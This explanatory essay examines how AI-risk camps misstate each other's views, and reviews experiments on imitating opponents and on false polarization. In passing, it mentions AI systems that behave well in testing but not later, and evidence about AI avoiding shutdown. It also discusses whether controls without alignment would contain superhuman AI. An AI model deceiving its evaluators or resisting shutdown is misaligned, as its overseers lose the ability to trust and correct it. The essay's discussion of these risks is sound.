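Later in 2025, members of both teams wrote a joint text, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had talked to both sides, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The text lists eleven points of agreement and explains where the two sides still differ.

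| Subject | Earlier description by the other side | Joint text |
|---|---|---|
| How capable Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become | "Minimally-intelligent and unagentic" | In the long run, AI could automate most cognitive tasks |
| How long they expect AI to stay a normal technology | Perhaps 50–100 years, offered as a guess | Humans will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Why they write little about AI improving itself | No reason given; the subject is "something of a sideshow" for them | They expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data |
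| How the *AI 2027* team expects progress to happen | Contrasted with gradual automation | Continuously, but accelerating when AI automates AI research |

These descriptions are more accurate than the earlier ones because each side could correct what the text said about it. That also makes them weak evidence that the two sides understood each other. Kokotajlo's team could approve a sentence about Narayanan and Kapoor without being able to write it. Neither side later had to describe the other's views without help, and Alexander, whom Narayanan and Kapoor had accused of talking past them, did not co-write the joint text.

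The search for agreement also hid part of the dispute about alignment. Everyone who signed agreed that alignment is unsolved and that it shouldn't be the only defence against misaligned AI. Kapoor and colleagues add that Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. But Narayanan and Kapoor had been much more confident in their own guide. They wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Someone who read only the joint text would probably think them more worried than they are.

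At a two-day workshop in July 2025, before anyone had drafted anything, three of the eventual authors and other participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were all surprised to find none. Members of the two teams had already debated each other at least three times, but had apparently still overestimated how much they disagreed about the next few years. They were right that they disagreed about the longer term.

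Narayanan and Kapoor, who took part in eight to ten moderated conversations in a year, prefer them to written rebuttals. They say people can correct a misunderstanding at once, and feel freer to ask stupid questions when they know they can edit the conversation before publishing it. That is plausible, but misstatements still happen in this format. Ngo and Yudkowsky were writing to each other live, with a moderator, when Yudkowsky changed Ngo's "mainly" to "only". Ngo could correct the mistake within a minute or so, before Yudkowsky had based an essay on it.

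### Where the misstatements came from

People often used the same word for different things, and "alignment" is the worst case. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people judge safety research by whether it can guarantee that superintelligent AI will be "aligned with human values". Yudkowsky asks for far less in *AGI Ruin*, where he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers aren't on course to achieve even that. Kapoor and colleagues define alignment as training AI to behave in line with "our values and expectations", which is a higher standard than Yudkowsky's minimum but needn't mean a guarantee.

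Someone could therefore agree with the joint text that alignment is unsolved, believe a guarantee is impossible, and still think Yudkowsky's minimum is easy to meet. A critic who says this person "admits alignment is unsolved" has quoted them correctly, but may lead readers to think the person shares Yudkowsky's fears.

The word "normal" caused similar trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that they had avoided the phrase "a normal technology" because they weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal. The joint text uses that phrase in the headings of its first two points.

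Other paraphrases went wrong because the original author had left out part of the argument. Yudkowsky told Ngo that some of the ideas behind his view "defeat my abilities as an explainer". Ngo had mostly been "poking Eliezer about his views", so about three weeks after the debate began he set out his own in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give dates or detailed scenarios because they think such forecasts make sense only within their opponents' worldview. The *AI 2027* team supplied its own estimate of 50–100 years and clearly labelled it a guess. If the guess had been badly wrong, Narayanan and Kapoor would have shared the blame.

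Views also change faster than critics update their descriptions. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can moved from 2028 to 2030 between April and November 2025, and his co-author Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Neither man's median was 2027 even when their scenario, AI 2027, came out. A critic who says the two men expected such AI in 2027 has confused a scenario they found plausible with their central forecast.

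Finally, critics describe camps whose members reject each other's reasons for a shared conclusion. Ngo, Shah and Christiano were all more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but Shah and Christiano had different reasons. Shah thought that AI might well acquire good enough goals without much work on alignment. Christiano put more weight on learning from experiments and on getting help from AI systems before they become dangerous, so refuting Shah's reason would not refute his. Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward that people could safely let an arbitrarily intelligent AI maximise as hard as possible.

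Even the line between the camps is unclear. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two as representing opposite directions on an axis with no agreed name. Narayanan and Kapoor deny being AI skeptics, and point out that someone could accept their economic argument but reject their safety argument.

### Imitating an opponent or improving the argument

When Shah wrote that people must "constrain the goals" of AI plans, he attributed to Yudkowsky a clear argument that Yudkowsky wouldn't have made. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the MIRI conversations, thinks critics do this too often. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he argues that people in a debate should mostly try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, by which he means correctly describing an opponent's beliefs and reasoning, not copying their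 jargon.

Bensinger regards what someone believes as a factual question, and warns that a critic who replaces a bad argument with a better one makes the original mistake harder to notice. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the AI series that skeptics read for the 2023 collaboration. Karnofsky finds that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

Zack M. Davis disagrees in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He usually wants to know what is true about the world, not what somebody else thinks about it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and doesn't think learning to do so is worth the time. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they point out his mistakes, because he would then hear about fewer of them. When a flawed criticism can be repaired, he would rather repair it and learn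 something, as programmers improve a colleague's suggested code before using it.

Steelmanning can also reveal agreement. A commenter under Bensinger's post recalls arguing with a religious person about free will for more than an hour before learning that the other person accepted the main point in their own terms, since they believed that humans have free will and that God knows the future. The commenter thought that trying to restate the argument in religious terms earlier would have saved most of the hour. Bensinger grants that steelmanning has its uses, but warns that as a general rule it gets in the way of understanding views that rest on unfamiliar assumptions. Yudkowsky's view of AI is a good example.

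Davis is right that a critic can find a flaw in Yudkowsky's argument without being able to imitate him. But Davis accepts that the ideological Turing test is a useful check on whether two people are talking past each other. Bensinger's standard is the right one when a critic claims to report what an opponent thinks, as all the critics in these disputes did at some point.

People often predict who would pass such a test without running one. Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky could pass for someone who disagrees with him, and a commenter on Christiano's post writes that Yudkowsky has admitted as much about the most promising approaches to alignment. Others are confident that they could pass for Yudkowsky. In experiments, however, writers have been unable to predict how convincing their own imitations of opponents would be.

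## Experiments in which people imitate their opponents

Several research teams have run experiments similar to what Caplan proposed, but on party politics, diet and vaccines instead of AI. In two of them, the other side mostly accepted people's imitations of their opponents. In a third, a computer analysis showed that the imitations misrepresented the other side. Both results can be true, because a statement can convince a reader without being typical of what believers write.

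### Democrats posing as Republicans

Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024), in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, report an experiment they ran in 2019. They recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned each to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", so about half had to pretend to belong to the other party. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for correct guesses.

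Democratic readers did no better than chance at telling statements by fellow Democrats from those by Republicans posing as Democrats, and Republican readers did equally badly at the equivalent task. Readers also thought the fake statements sounded just as partisan as the real ones, so the impostors had neither understated nor exaggerated the other side's partisanship.

Mastroianni and colleagues measured the readers' performance with *d-prime*, a statistic from research on how well people detect faint signals. It compares how often readers accept real statements with how often they accept imitations:

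d-prime = z(share of real statements called real) − z(share of imitations called real)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 84% becomes about 1. If readers call 60% of real statements real and 50% of imitations real, d-prime is about 0.25. When half the statements are imitations, those readers are right 55% of the time. If they call 60% of both kinds real, d-prime is zero.

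The subtraction corrects for readers who trust almost everybody. A reader who calls every statement real is right about all the real ones but hasn't told them apart from the fake ones. The readers in this experiment called statements real too often, and their d-prime was close to zero regardless of which party a statement was attributed to.

The imitations still differed from the real statements in ways that readers either missed or didn't know how to interpret. Nichols trained several statistical models on the texts, and one of them could tell real from fake about 70% of the time. Adding BERT, an early language model, later improved on that.

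Readers were also no better at spotting impostors in their own party than in the other one, so the believers Caplan wanted as judges had no advantage here. Perhaps a 100-word statement about belonging to a party leaves little room for mistakes that only a member would notice. A commenter on the study took the extreme case, arguing that anybody can write "I am a Republican" and no reader could tell whether it was true. The commenter thought judges need to ask questions. Another commenter, who had tried the test online, judged a statement real because it was long, rambling and contained a local anecdote. Those features are a reasonable clue to whether someone is making things up, but they are unrelated to what Republicans believe.

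Mastroianni and colleagues agree that asking for longer statements, or questioning the writers, might expose more impostors. They add that real believers might also struggle to write 1,000 convincing words, or look suspicious under questioning.

Each writer predicted what share of readers would believe them. The average prediction was about right, but individual predictions were nearly useless for judging how well a writer had done, with at most a slight relation among Republicans. Strong partisans imitated the other party as well as moderates did, and having friends or relatives in that party made little difference. If AI researchers are similar, their confidence that they could pass for Yudkowsky is not evidence that they could.

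### Reasons the other side agrees with

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked for separate reasons instead of a personal statement. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of three disputes in Britain: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. A further 1,200 people, 200 from each side, rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side of the dispute rated each reason.

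Brand and colleagues set two criteria for passing. Under the *absolute* criterion, an imitation passed if a believer rated it 6 or 7. Under the *relative* criterion, it passed if a believer rated it at least as high as the average rating believers gave their own side's genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Writers and whom they imitated | Believers' average rating of genuine reasons | Believers' average rating of imitations | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
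|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

Judged against what real non-vegans wrote, vegans did as well at this as their opponents. Their pass rate on the absolute criterion was much lower, at 32% against 71% for non-vegans, but the two groups rated arguments differently. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans had written, rating them 4.49 on average. Many people who eat meat have no strong views about why, so even a perfect imitation would seldom have got a 6 from them. Vegans agreed strongly with nearly any argument for veganism, so it was easy to score well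 by imitating them.

The relative criterion has the opposite fault. Non-vegans' average of 4.49 rounds down to 4, so a vegan's imitation could pass with a rating of 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree". Vaccine opponents' average of 5.57 rounds up to 6, so the two criteria should give the same pass rate for people imitating them, but the reported rates are 49% and 54%.

The average ratings are easier to interpret. In all six rows, believers agreed slightly less with imitations than with genuine reasons, by 0.03 to 0.75 points. A 1972 experiment found a difference in the same direction, according to an account quoted by Econlib. Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Both hawks and doves rejected more of the statements the other side wrote for them than of those their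 own side wrote.

Brand and colleagues conclude that people on both sides were competent at giving reasons their opponents would endorse. They leave open whether pass rates of 54% to 71% are surprisingly high or low. Real believers wouldn't score 100% either, because many genuine reasons fall below their own side's average, so the share of genuine reasons that pass would be a better baseline.

A bigger problem with copying the method is that the raters scored how much they agreed with each reason, not whether they thought a believer had written it. A skeptic imitating a concerned researcher could write that competition tempts AI companies to take risks. Concerned raters would agree, but so would many skeptics, and the answer would not show that the writer knew why concerned researchers think alignment is hard. Genuine believers can also score poorly, since optimists such as Shah and Christiano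 have different reasons for their optimism and might disagree with each other's.

Brand and colleagues wanted to measure content, so before anyone rated the reasons, they also put everything into the first person and removed sarcasm and insults. One writer had described vaccine opponents as idiots who expect to become magnetic, and the raters saw a first-person sentence about expecting to become magnetic. But a writer who can't describe the other side without sneering would fail in Caplan's chat room, so the pass rates may overstate how well some people can impersonate their opponents.

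People who often read about a topic or often discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. On vaccines, people who talked with opponents at least most months did slightly worse, if anything. On veganism, both activities went with a lower absolute pass rate, but this may only be because vegans discuss veganism more than others and the absolute criterion was unfair to them. Brand and colleagues had expected the opposite. They point out that people may misreport how they spend their time, and that many hours of discussion may expose someone to only the same few opponents and arguments.

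Those who passed thought slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of them rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, under the relative criterion, 58% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 56% of those who failed. With differences this small, a researcher's contempt for the other side is weak evidence of whether the researcher can state its reasons. Other researchers use imitation as a treatment and not a test. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had people defend opposing views to reduce hostility.

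### Convincing imitations that are unrepresentative

In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) paid supporters and opponents of the US health care law known as Obamacare to describe the most common arguments for and against it. Participants had only a limited ability to reproduce the other side's perspective.

Yeomans used natural language processing, software that analyses text, to measure the biases and blind spots in what people wrote. Such software can compare how often two groups use particular words or raise particular topics. Impostors show a bias when they bring up an argument more often than believers do, and a blind spot when they seldom mention one that believers often use.

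This kind of comparison can expose errors that no reader would notice. Suppose 30% of the law's real opponents mention their insurance premiums, but only 10% of the people imitating them do. A program that compares several hundred statements will easily find the gap. But even a reader who knew about the gap, and judged statements one at a time by calling them real only if they mentioned premiums, would be right just 60% of the time, because 70% of the real statements don't mention them.

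This probably explains how a model could be right about 70% of the time in the experiment on Democrats and Republicans while readers did no better than chance. The partisans in Yeomans's study also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitated ones. The two studies therefore have similar results for readers, and their results for writers differ less than their titles suggest.

The writers' tasks differed too. Yeomans asked for the most common arguments, so giving a rare one was a mistake, even if some believers use it. Mastroianni and colleagues asked for one person's reasons, and some real Republicans have unusual reasons for being Republican. Mastroianni suggests the choice of issue might also explain why Yeomans and Brand and colleagues got different results.

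A critic who writes about "what the doomers think" needs to know both the reasons concerned researchers give and which of them are common, while a critic answering Hubinger only needs to know Hubinger's reasons. Suppose 50 skeptics write essays in the voice of a concerned researcher, and every essay is about careless companies and none mentions the difficulty of overseeing systems whose work people can't check. Concerned readers might accept every essay, because each one could have come from a colleague, but anyone who read all 50 would get a badly distorted idea of what concerned researchers worry about.

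In Yeomans's study, imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, whereas people usually expect a straw man to exaggerate. Some skeptics in the 2023 collaboration also made the concerned side's views sound less extreme than they were.

Yeomans also found that politically sophisticated people described their own side better than less sophisticated people did, but were no better at describing their opponents' side. If the same is true of AI researchers, expertise would help them explain only their own views.

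### Imitating a specialist

Most British adults have heard the arguments about Brexit for years, and most Americans know which party wants to limit immigration. Many arguments about alignment are more technical and less widely known, even among AI experts, as Field's survey showed. Experiments by Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, are a better guide to how people imitate others on specialised subjects.

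Collins could not do the physicists' calculations or build their equipment, but he believed he had learned to talk and reason about their work as they did. He calls this *interactional expertise*. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) describes a test of it. A physicist in the field sent Collins and another physicist the same seven technical questions. The rules excluded mathematics. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers and tried to work out which were Collins's. Seven could not tell, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

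He repeated the exercise with eight new questions in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. This time other people answered as well, and judges marked each answer from 1 (does not know the physics) to 4 (knows it), for a maximum of 32. The table gives average marks from *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016).

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
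|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from a gravitational-wave physicist's department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists clearly distinguished their colleagues and Collins from everybody else. The social scientists with no knowledge of the field gave everyone similar marks. One of the two physicists from other specialities who marked the answers also gave all four groups almost the same marks. If members of the public judged a test on alignment, they would probably pass anyone who sounded technical.

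The astronomers and astrophysicists knew a good deal of physics, had heard talks on gravitational waves and worked near people who studied them, but specialists found them only slightly more convincing than the social scientists. A machine learning researcher who has never worked on alignment may be in the same position, knowing the methods but not having taken part in the arguments. However, only a handful of people were marked, and most of the physics questions had answers that specialists agreed on. Two researchers concerned about alignment might sincerely give opposite answers to the same question about it.

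Collins's own knowledge was out of date on one question, about why physicists might build a detector underground. He believed the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, which had been the accepted answer about ten years earlier. Specialists had since decided that ripples in the ground were a bigger problem, so when he marked the physicists' answers, he thought they were wrong. A critic who learned the case for AI risk before large language models existed could make the same mistake and accuse a concerned researcher of not understanding the concerned view.

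Other games suggest that long exposure to a group makes imitating it much easier. Blind people, who talk with sighted people all their lives, passed as sighted 86% of the time, whereas sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a later project, secular people were better at pretending to be religious in Sicily, where Catholicism is everywhere, than in the Netherlands.

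This seems to conflict with Brand and colleagues' finding that time spent talking with opponents didn't help. But almost everyone in their study had already heard the common arguments, so a few more conversations may have added little. Exposure could make a large difference for people who haven't already absorbed the other side's view. Leike and Hubinger, who are colleagues, could probably each write a fair imitation of the other. We have less reason to expect that of a machine learning researcher who knows the concerned side mainly from headlines.

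### What a test on alignment would need

Nobody appears to have published a blind imitation test on AI risk. The 2023 collaboration came closest, but nobody judged its summaries blind. The experiments on other topics suggest how to design such a test and what could go wrong.

The organisers would first have to choose a specific view for people to imitate, such as "current methods will probably fail to align AI systems that are much more capable than people". The label "concerned" is too broad, because it describes a forecast of catastrophe and not a view about alignment. Organisers could survey the participants, find those who firmly accept or reject the claim, and divide each group into writers and judges. Every writer would produce a sincere statement and an imitation of the other side, so that the same people wrote both the real and the fake entries.

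Statements would have to be long enough for mistakes to show. In 100 words, a skeptic imitating a believer can say that AI may pursue the wrong goals and that nobody knows how to prevent it. In 800 words, the skeptic has to explain why an AI that behaves well in testing might not do so later, and decide which objections a believer would bother to answer. The organisers shouldn't edit the statements for tone.

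After reading a statement, judges should be able to send the writer questions. These should be questions the writer can't answer by copying from a published essay, such as how a recent experiment ought to change the forecast. The organisers would have to ask real believers the same questions, because their answers sometimes look wrong. For example, Ume, a concerned participant, would have been reassured by evidence that AI systems could avoid shutdown, so judges might well have thought Ume was only imitating someone concerned.

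*Intellectual Turing Test Results* describes an informal test in which supporters and opponents of social justice activism tried to pass for each other. The blogger who wrote it, a supporter, convinced 75% of readers that he was an opponent. But among the sincere entries by supporters, his tied for the one readers were most likely to call fake, possibly because he had written it in a hurry. One statement is too little evidence to judge whether a particular person understands the other side.

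The judges should be people who hold the view, with a second panel of outsiders for comparison. If those who hold the view can spot the impostors and the outsiders can't, the impostors are getting something wrong about the view. If both panels do equally well, they are probably picking up on style, as with the rambling anecdote.

Because the camps are small and many people who write about alignment have published their views, a judge may recognise a colleague's favourite example or turn of phrase. Experiments on national politics don't have this problem. Organisers could ask judges to report when they think they know the author, and leave those judgments out. It would also help to recruit writers who aren't famous, although the test would then tell us less about the people whose disputes get the most attention.

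Participants could also have an AI system write the imitation, which was hardly an option in 2019, and judges would not reliably notice. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices. They could tell human writing from AI writing more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. The organisers would therefore need to watch participants write, or they might end up testing a chatbot on alignment instead of the participants.

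Using AI systems as judges would be cheap, but researchers would first need to check their judgments against those of people who hold the views being imitated. When Mastroianni and colleagues gave 48 of their statements to GPT-4 in May 2024, it classified even more of the fakes as real than people did. Current models are far more capable and might do better.

The number of judgments needed depends on how small an ability to detect impostors the organisers want to find. If half of the statements are real, a judge who can't tell the difference is right 50% of the time. Let p be the judges' true accuracy. To have an 80% chance of finding that p differs from 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the organisers need about n independent judgments:

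n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

| Judges' true accuracy | d-prime, if both kinds of mistake are equally common | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.25 | 783 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 194 |
| 65% | 0.77 | 85 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 47 |

Halving the advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of judgments.

A small test is likely to find no significant difference even when judges can spot some of the impostors, and the organisers might wrongly announce that everybody had passed. To support that claim, they should decide beforehand what level of accuracy by the judges would count as failing, then show that the judges' accuracy was below it. If the limit is 60% and the judges are only guessing, this takes about 190 judgments.

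These figures assume that the judgments are independent, but they won't be. Some judges are more perceptive than others, so ten judgments from one person provide less information than one each from ten people. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, 40 judges who read ten statements each make 400 judgments, equivalent to about 211 independent ones. If 20 judges read 20 statements each, the 400 judgments are equivalent to only about 138. Judgments about the same statement are correlated too, so the organisers also need plenty of writers.

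A test with 20 writers and 40 judges from each side would need about 120 people and could detect impostors if the judges were right roughly 60% of the time. Recruiting that many would be hard, since AE Studio's survey reached only about 125 alignment researchers. But a test with the 22 participants of the 2023 collaboration would have been much too small. If all 11 concerned participants had judged ten statements each, their 110 judgments would have provided as much information as about 58 independent ones, enough to detect impostors reliably only if the judges were right about 68% of the time.

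## Studies of how people estimate what others believe

In the imitation experiments, each writer had to pass as a single opponent. Estimating what opponents believe as a group is a different skill, which psychologists have tested for decades, mostly on American students and voters. They have usually found that people overestimate how far apart two groups' views are, an error called false polarization. If AI researchers make the same mistake, they believe the other side's views are more extreme than they really are.

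### Measuring the exaggeration

Researchers ask the members of two groups for their own views, and then for estimates of each group's average. A simple measure of false polarization is a ratio:

ratio = perceived gap between the groups ÷ actual gap between the groups

Suppose concerned researchers and skeptics rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they support outside testing of AI models. The concerned researchers average 75 and the skeptics 60, so the actual gap is 15 points. If people estimate the averages as 85 and 45, they perceive a gap of 40 points, and the ratio of the perceived gap to the actual gap is about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean they judged the gap correctly, and a ratio below 1 would mean they underestimated it.

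People can estimate the gap between two groups correctly and still be wrong about both groups. If the actual figures are 75 and 60, estimates of 55 and 40 get the 15-point gap right, but each is 20 points too low. *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) found errors of this kind in American election surveys. For example, people thought that both parties held more liberal views on the rights of accused criminals than the parties actually held. The ratio of the perceived gap to the actual gap is also sensitive to small errors when the actual gap is small. If two groups differ by one point and people think they differ by five, the ratio is 5, but the error is only four points.

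The term "false polarization" can mislead. In *False polarization*, Fernbach and Van Boven (2021) point out that the groups in these studies do disagree, and that people are wrong only about how much.

### How much people exaggerate

Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, asked 59 Stanford students about the 1986 death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man hit by a car as he fled from white pursuers in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. The students included 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 who called themselves politically neutral. After reading a one-page summary of the case, they rated how strongly they believed various statements about it, and estimated how the liberals and conservatives in the study would rate the same statements. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which higher scores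 are more hostile to the pursuers.

| | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 63.2 | 54.2 | 8.9 | |
| Liberals' estimates | 68.9 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 4.1 |
| Conservatives' estimates | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| Neutral students' estimates | 74.1 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 4.6 |

The students expected the average conservative to be more favourable to the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives was. Conservatives made this mistake about their own side too, and neutral students were no more accurate than partisans.

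Other questions produced much lower ratios. When the students rated the accuracy of the defence lawyers' closing statement, liberals and conservatives differed by 28.8 points, and the three groups estimated gaps of 40 to 49 points. In a separate study of abortion, 52 members of campus groups rated their sympathy for women in six scenarios. The two sides differed by 2.0 points, while the pro-choice members estimated 3.3 and the pro-life members 3.7. Both sides slightly underestimated the gap on one question, where 57% of pro-life students and 12% of pro-choice students expected most unwanted babies to find adoptive parents if courts restricted abortion.

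These were small samples from one university. Westfall and colleagues used more than 20,000 responses to the American National Election Study, a national survey that asked about ten issues, such as defence spending and health insurance, over four decades. The perceived gap between Democrats and Republicans was larger than the actual one on every issue, often about twice as large.

That figure is imperfect because the survey asked people to place "the Democratic party" and "the Republican party" on each scale, but the researchers took the actual positions from ordinary citizens who identified with each party. Someone who thought of a party as its politicians might have described them correctly and still have counted as exaggerating. The researchers also left out the 4.9% of respondents who mostly got the parties the wrong way round, which raised the average perceived gap.

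For *The Perception Gap* (2019), More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, surveyed 2,100 Americans on issues such as climate change and police conduct. Democrats and Republicans thought that almost twice as many of their opponents held "extreme" views as really did.

People also misjudge what their opponents think of them. Psychologists call beliefs about what others think of us *meta-perceptions*. In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) studied a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and followed another 2,707 people over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, but each side thought the other did so about twice as strongly as it actually did.

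The pattern also appears outside the United States. *The general fault in our fault lines* (Ashcroft-Jones, Ayacaxli and colleagues, 2021) repeated two American experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a division between local groups in each country. People again had inaccurate and overly negative ideas of what the other group thought. When the researchers told them about this error, they attributed less negative motives to that group. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) describes a similar study of Jews and Arabs, in which the vast majority of both groups opposed violence but each thought the other much less opposed to it.

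*Misperceptions about Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2021) reviewed 79 papers on subjects ranging from income to vaccination and pooled the data from 51 of them to measure how common misperceptions are. It counted an estimate as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that standard, only 20% of the questions were answered correctly by more than half of respondents.

This is less bad than it sounds, because even if people's estimates followed a bell curve centred on the truth, only about 38% would fall within half a standard deviation of it. The direction of the errors is better evidence of systematic error. Random mistakes should fall about equally on both sides of the truth, but in more than half of the papers, at least two and a half times as many people erred on one side as on the other. The errors were also no smaller when the true answer was near the middle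 of the scale. That counts against the idea that people choose the middle when they are unsure, which might explain much of the error in the 2022 survey of language researchers.

### Whether the errors are real

A Democrat who tells a pollster that most Republicans hold some ugly view may be insulting Republicans instead of estimating what they believe. Researchers can discourage this by paying for accurate answers. Bursztyn and Yang found that paying made no systematic difference to how many people were wrong, but they compared studies on different subjects. Paying a random half of the people in one study would be a more convincing test.

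Dislike does not explain the Howard Beach results well, because the neutral students had no side to defend and conservatives had no reason to insult their own side. The experiments in 26 countries also suggest that people meant what they said, since someone who was only venting would have had no mistaken belief to correct.

The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Researchers who study misperceptions have a reason to ask about things that people get wrong, and Bursztyn and Yang concede that journals may favour papers that find errors. For the Howard Beach study, Robinson and colleagues deliberately chose statements that reflected badly on either the pursuers or the victim. Students would expect liberals and conservatives to disagree about those, but the two groups disagreed only a little, and a small actual gap makes the ratio large. The studies therefore show that people often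 exaggerate, but the typical ratio of about two might be lower for a random sample of questions.

The wording of a question can also lead people to exaggerate. In the abortion study, the researchers asked about the "typical" member of each side, and some people may have pictured the most distinctive member instead of the average one. But students also exaggerated when Robinson and colleagues asked about Howard Beach and specified that they wanted the average for participants who had placed themselves at the two most liberal or the two most conservative points of a seven-point scale.

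These studies use surveys to measure people's actual views, and people may hide an unpopular opinion. If they do, their opponents' estimates might be closer to the truth than they appear. Bursztyn and Yang say that hiding opinions mattered in research on social distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic, though other studies that checked for it found little effect.

### Why opponents look more extreme than they are

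Robinson and colleagues explain their results by *naive realism*, people's conviction that they see the world as it is. People with this conviction expect any reasonable person with the same facts to agree with them. They attribute disagreement to ideology, self-interest or a failure to understand the facts. If they attribute it to ideology, they expect that ideology to affect the other side's views on every related question, so they predict that those views will be extreme and consistent.

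The students' answers fit this account. Liberals rated the influence of political beliefs on their own view of the case at 4.2, and conservatives rated it at 3.7. Both groups rated the influence on other people, including those on their own side, between 5.1 and 5.7. *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) reports that people thought existing beliefs affected others more than themselves, regardless of their age, gender, ethnicity or education. According to *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (2022), members of both American parties see their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral. The equivalent for an AI researcher would be thinking that the other side hasn't understood the arguments.

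People may also project the strength of their own feelings. Someone who cares deeply about an issue may assume that their opponents care as much, and so imagine them at the far end of the other side. Westfall and colleagues found that people with more extreme views perceived a larger gap between the parties. Each person also tended to perceive a larger gap on the issues where their own view was more extreme, so the result doesn't come only from people who choose the ends of every scale.

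Projecting an opinion onto others makes the two sides seem closer than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of projecting its strength. The most worried participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament may have done this when they overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk. It is less common in politics. In the 17 papers where Bursztyn and Yang could compare people's own views with their estimates of others' views, people mostly thought that their own group agreed with them and that the other group thought the opposite.

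Labels make the exaggeration worse. Fernbach and Van Boven write that once people sort others into categories, they overestimate the differences between the categories and underestimate the variety within each. A map of red and blue states makes Americans look more divided than a map in shades of purple does. People then judge a group by its *prototype*, an imagined member with all of its distinctive features. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* (2024) cites an earlier survey in which people guessed that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual. The true figures were 2.2% and 6%. Part of this error may come from people's general trouble with small percentages, but the stereotypes of the rich Republican and the gay Democrat probably contributed.

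Fernbach and Van Boven add that anger strengthens these habits. People whom researchers had made angry about Hurricane Katrina and a mass shooting perceived a wider gap between Democrats and Republicans.

Even someone with none of these biases could be misled by hearing mostly from the most extreme opponents. Suppose a camp has 100 members. Ten hold an extreme view and write ten posts a month each, and the other 90 write one each. The extreme members then write 100 of the 190 posts, or 53%, and a reader who treats the posts as a fair sample will think about half the camp is extreme. More in Common found that only 26% of Americans share political posts on social media. Their estimates of their opponents' views were off by 29 points on average, compared with 18 for everyone else, so readers also hear about their opponents from people who misjudge them more than most.

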